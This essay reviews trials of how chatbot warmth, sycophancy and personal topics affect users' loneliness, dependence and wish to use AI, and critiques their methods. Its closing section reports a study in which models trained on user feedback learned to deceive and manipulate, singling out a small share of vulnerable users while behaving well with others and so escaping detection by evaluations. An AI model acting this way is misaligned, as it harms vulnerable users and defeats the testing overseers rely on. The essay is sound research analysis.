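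Transcripts that users donate have an advantage over most viewing records because they contain both what the system wrote and how the person responded. But it is hard to know how far to trust the users' selection. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot could choose which screenshots to share, and they may well have left out the conversations that embarrassed them most.

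Panel studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Only 439 of them answered again about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

A company can study its own logs without recruiting volunteers. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI analysed over 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some users. Engadget wrote that higher use "translates to" higher loneliness, but lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more. This is the same problem of separating selection from influence, and a much larger log would not solve it.

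### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

The same collaboration ran a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Because everyone used the chatbot, the trial can't show how using it compares with not using it.

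The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users at the end, after adjusting for time spent. But the assigned condition affected time spent, which was 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. Adjusting for it therefore compares groups that random assignment no longer makes alike. The revised version, from October 2025, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, although people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. An analyst with only the logs would have seen this link between use and worse outcomes and could easily have blamed the chatbot.

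Those outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed whether people in the same trial would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. Participants could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
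|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

In the personal group, the share choosing AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the non-personal group, and the share choosing a human fell by about 9. This is one of the field's more direct measurements of a preference shift, because every group answered the same question about the same two options.

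The "before" columns show a weakness in the study. Chance would rarely produce a starting gap of 11 points between randomly assigned groups of about 330 people. The gap may have arisen because the researchers excluded people who missed tasks or surveys, which left only 981 of the 2,539 who enrolled. If different kinds of people dropped out of each group, the groups were no longer comparable. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting answers, but that can't correct for everything else that may have differed.

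It is also unclear how much of the change reflects a shift in preferences rather than new information, which can also change people's choices from test menus. Someone who has never discussed a personal problem with a chatbot may be surprised by how well it goes, and choose it next time because they now know what to expect.

### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments that help show what people learned. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a human. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

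Shi and colleagues conclude that interacting with AI increased people's willingness to choose it again. Their counts of who chose what at the start suggest a different emphasis:

| Assigned partner | People | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap came from people who talked to a human and then became keener on humans. They had found the stranger much less judgemental than they expected. The two questions were worded differently, so the changes are approximate, and more people dropped out of the human group because of failed connections and short conversations. Still, the experiments are at least as good evidence that talking to a stranger can make people favour humans more as that talking to AI makes them favour AI more.

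### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

In the largest of these trials, Kirk and colleagues distinguished two things that people usually mean by a preference. Liking is how pleasant something is while it lasts, and wanting is the desire to have it again. People with an addiction can want something without liking it, as when a gambler who no longer enjoys gambling keeps going back. The trial tested whether this also happens to people who use chatbots.

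Kirk and colleagues enrolled 2,028 British adults in the trial between April and June 2025 and had them talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the chatbot, a version of Llama 3.1, warmer or colder by adding a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal activity. They used five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with about 400 people on each. They also randomly assigned people to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and gave half the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

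A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can persuade a chatbot to drop an instruction. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, models following instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. A stable manner mattered because the words in each conversation were different, so the chatbot's manner was all that people in the same group had in common.

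| Measure (0 to 100) | Warm chatbots minus cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 (3.2 to 8.5) |

Kirk and colleagues see a separation of wanting from liking, because the warm chatbots lost much of their appeal while sadness at the end of each week grew. But people still found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones in the twentieth session, and a comparison of the two groups at the end would have shown the warm chatbots ahead on both liking and wanting. The separation appears only in how the two measures changed over time, and part of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

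The evidence from individuals is mixed. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23.0 per cent of participants, a pattern Kirk and colleagues call a sign of dependency. But wanting rose for 68.2 per cent of all participants and liking fell for 41.1 per cent. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28 per cent (0.682 × 0.411) would show the pattern, so it was slightly rarer than expected by chance. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people, warm chatbots produced the pattern in about one more than cold chatbots did, although the statistical support is modest (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test).

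Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that required people to give something up. At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. Their odds of doing so were about twice as high as those of people in a companion study who had talked to a chatbot only once. But on average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm chatbots than to cold ones.

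The increase in people's intention to seek companionship is the result closest to a preference shift. The researchers asked about AI companionship in general, both before and after, so all the groups were rating the same thing. But a difference between warm and cold chatbots could arise partly because the cold ones put people off, so they may not be a neutral baseline. Moderate warmth, at a strength of 0.5, had the biggest effect on people's intentions. The median model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of about 0.3.

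The topic mattered at least as much as the manner. People who discussed emotional subjects were 7.5 points more likely to seek AI companionship afterwards than people who debated policy. Shi and colleagues found a similar result with a different model, country and question, so it is fairly likely that talking to a chatbot about personal matters makes people more willing to do so again.

The trial also deals with a problem in personalised feeds, where the system and the user learn at the same time. Kirk and colleagues assigned memory at random, so they could measure the effect of the system's knowledge of a person. That knowledge made little difference to most outcomes.

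### Agreeable chatbots and other people

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower trait, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and support their views whether or not they are right. Between January and April 2026, 1,364 Americans took part in a three-week trial with four groups. Three discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the fourth had no sessions.

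Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. The preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 s.d.) in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did.

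The weekly question was about the chatbot each person had been using, so the two groups were rating different things. If the sycophantic chatbot was nicer to talk to, people would be more inclined to return to it even if their tastes had not changed. The difference appeared early and then persisted, which also fits the explanation that people liked that chatbot more. People did feel more understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this can't be because it was learning about them, since the researchers wiped its memory after each session.

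In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 per cent. Offering the same choice to every group at the end of the three weeks would have shown whether using a sycophantic chatbot had strengthened people's preference for sycophancy.

### After the chatbot has gone

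None of these month-long trials measured what people wanted after a period without the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues asked about companionship on the last day, just after a final conversation. In their accompanying study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered about a month later, with no further AI conversations in the study. The chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on their intentions by then (+1.3 points). That suggests one session does not leave a lasting desire, but it can't show whether twenty sessions would.

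Another trial did follow people afterwards, though it measured loneliness and AI use instead of preferences. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 daily ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. As in the Facebook trial, participants were already using the system before the trial began. Two weeks after the ban ended, the 14-day group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But 326 people also shared data from their ChatGPT accounts, which showed no significant difference between the groups. People may have misjudged their own use, or the smaller sample may have missed a real change. The 14-day group was also slightly less lonely. These results don't show whether people wanted AI less, since they could have used it less because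 they had found another way to do the work.

Zhao and colleagues' software, which blocked more than thirty AI assistants, could help fill the gap in the other trials. Researchers could assign people to warm or cold chatbots for a month, block all assistants for the next month, and then let both groups choose between the same unfamiliar chatbots and a human listener.

### Changing minds about policies and changing wants

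Most experiments on how chatbots influence people last one session and measure beliefs or attitudes. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views. Other experiments measure actions, such as one mentioned in *Tailored to you* (2026), in which people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

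Kirk and colleagues' trial contains both kinds of measurement, so it shows the difference well. In the policy debates, the chatbot always argued in favour, and people rated their support for the policy before and after each conversation. An increase would be persuasion. The question about companionship asked the same people whether they would come back for more. A person might finish a debate convinced that the policy is a good idea and with no wish to talk to a chatbot again. Another might disagree with everything it wrote and look forward to the next argument. (Kirk and colleagues have left the analysis of their persuasion tasks for a separate paper.)

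Persuasion could still change what people want. If a chatbot convinces someone that their friends are unreliable, that person may start to prefer talking to chatbots. To detect this, researchers would need to measure the belief first and the preference some weeks later.

### Training on users' approval

In these trials, researchers set the chatbot's behaviour by hand, so the results don't show whether a chatbot would learn to influence people by itself. That question is closer to the one about incentives in recommender training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to get positive feedback from users. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate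 those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

The users were simulated, so how easily they gave in depended on the researchers' setup. The result shows that this kind of training can find and exploit a weakness when there is one. The result also concerns approval, which a chatbot can win by deceiving someone without changing what they want.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of chatbots, most participants chose the sycophantic one after a few messages. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, first impressions exaggerated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. A company that trained its models on such early reactions would reward both sycophancy and warmth. But the chatbots in these two trials weren't trained on participants' reactions, so the results show only how real people respond to traits that feedback could encourage. Williams and Carroll did show what such training can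 produce, but with simulated users.

Targeting would also make the effects hard to find, because a trial that compares averages can easily miss a large change in 2 per cent of users. Tests with scripted users would be no better unless the scripts included the signs of vulnerability that the chatbot had learned to respond to. Transcripts might be more useful, because researchers could search them for replies that only one kind of user gets.
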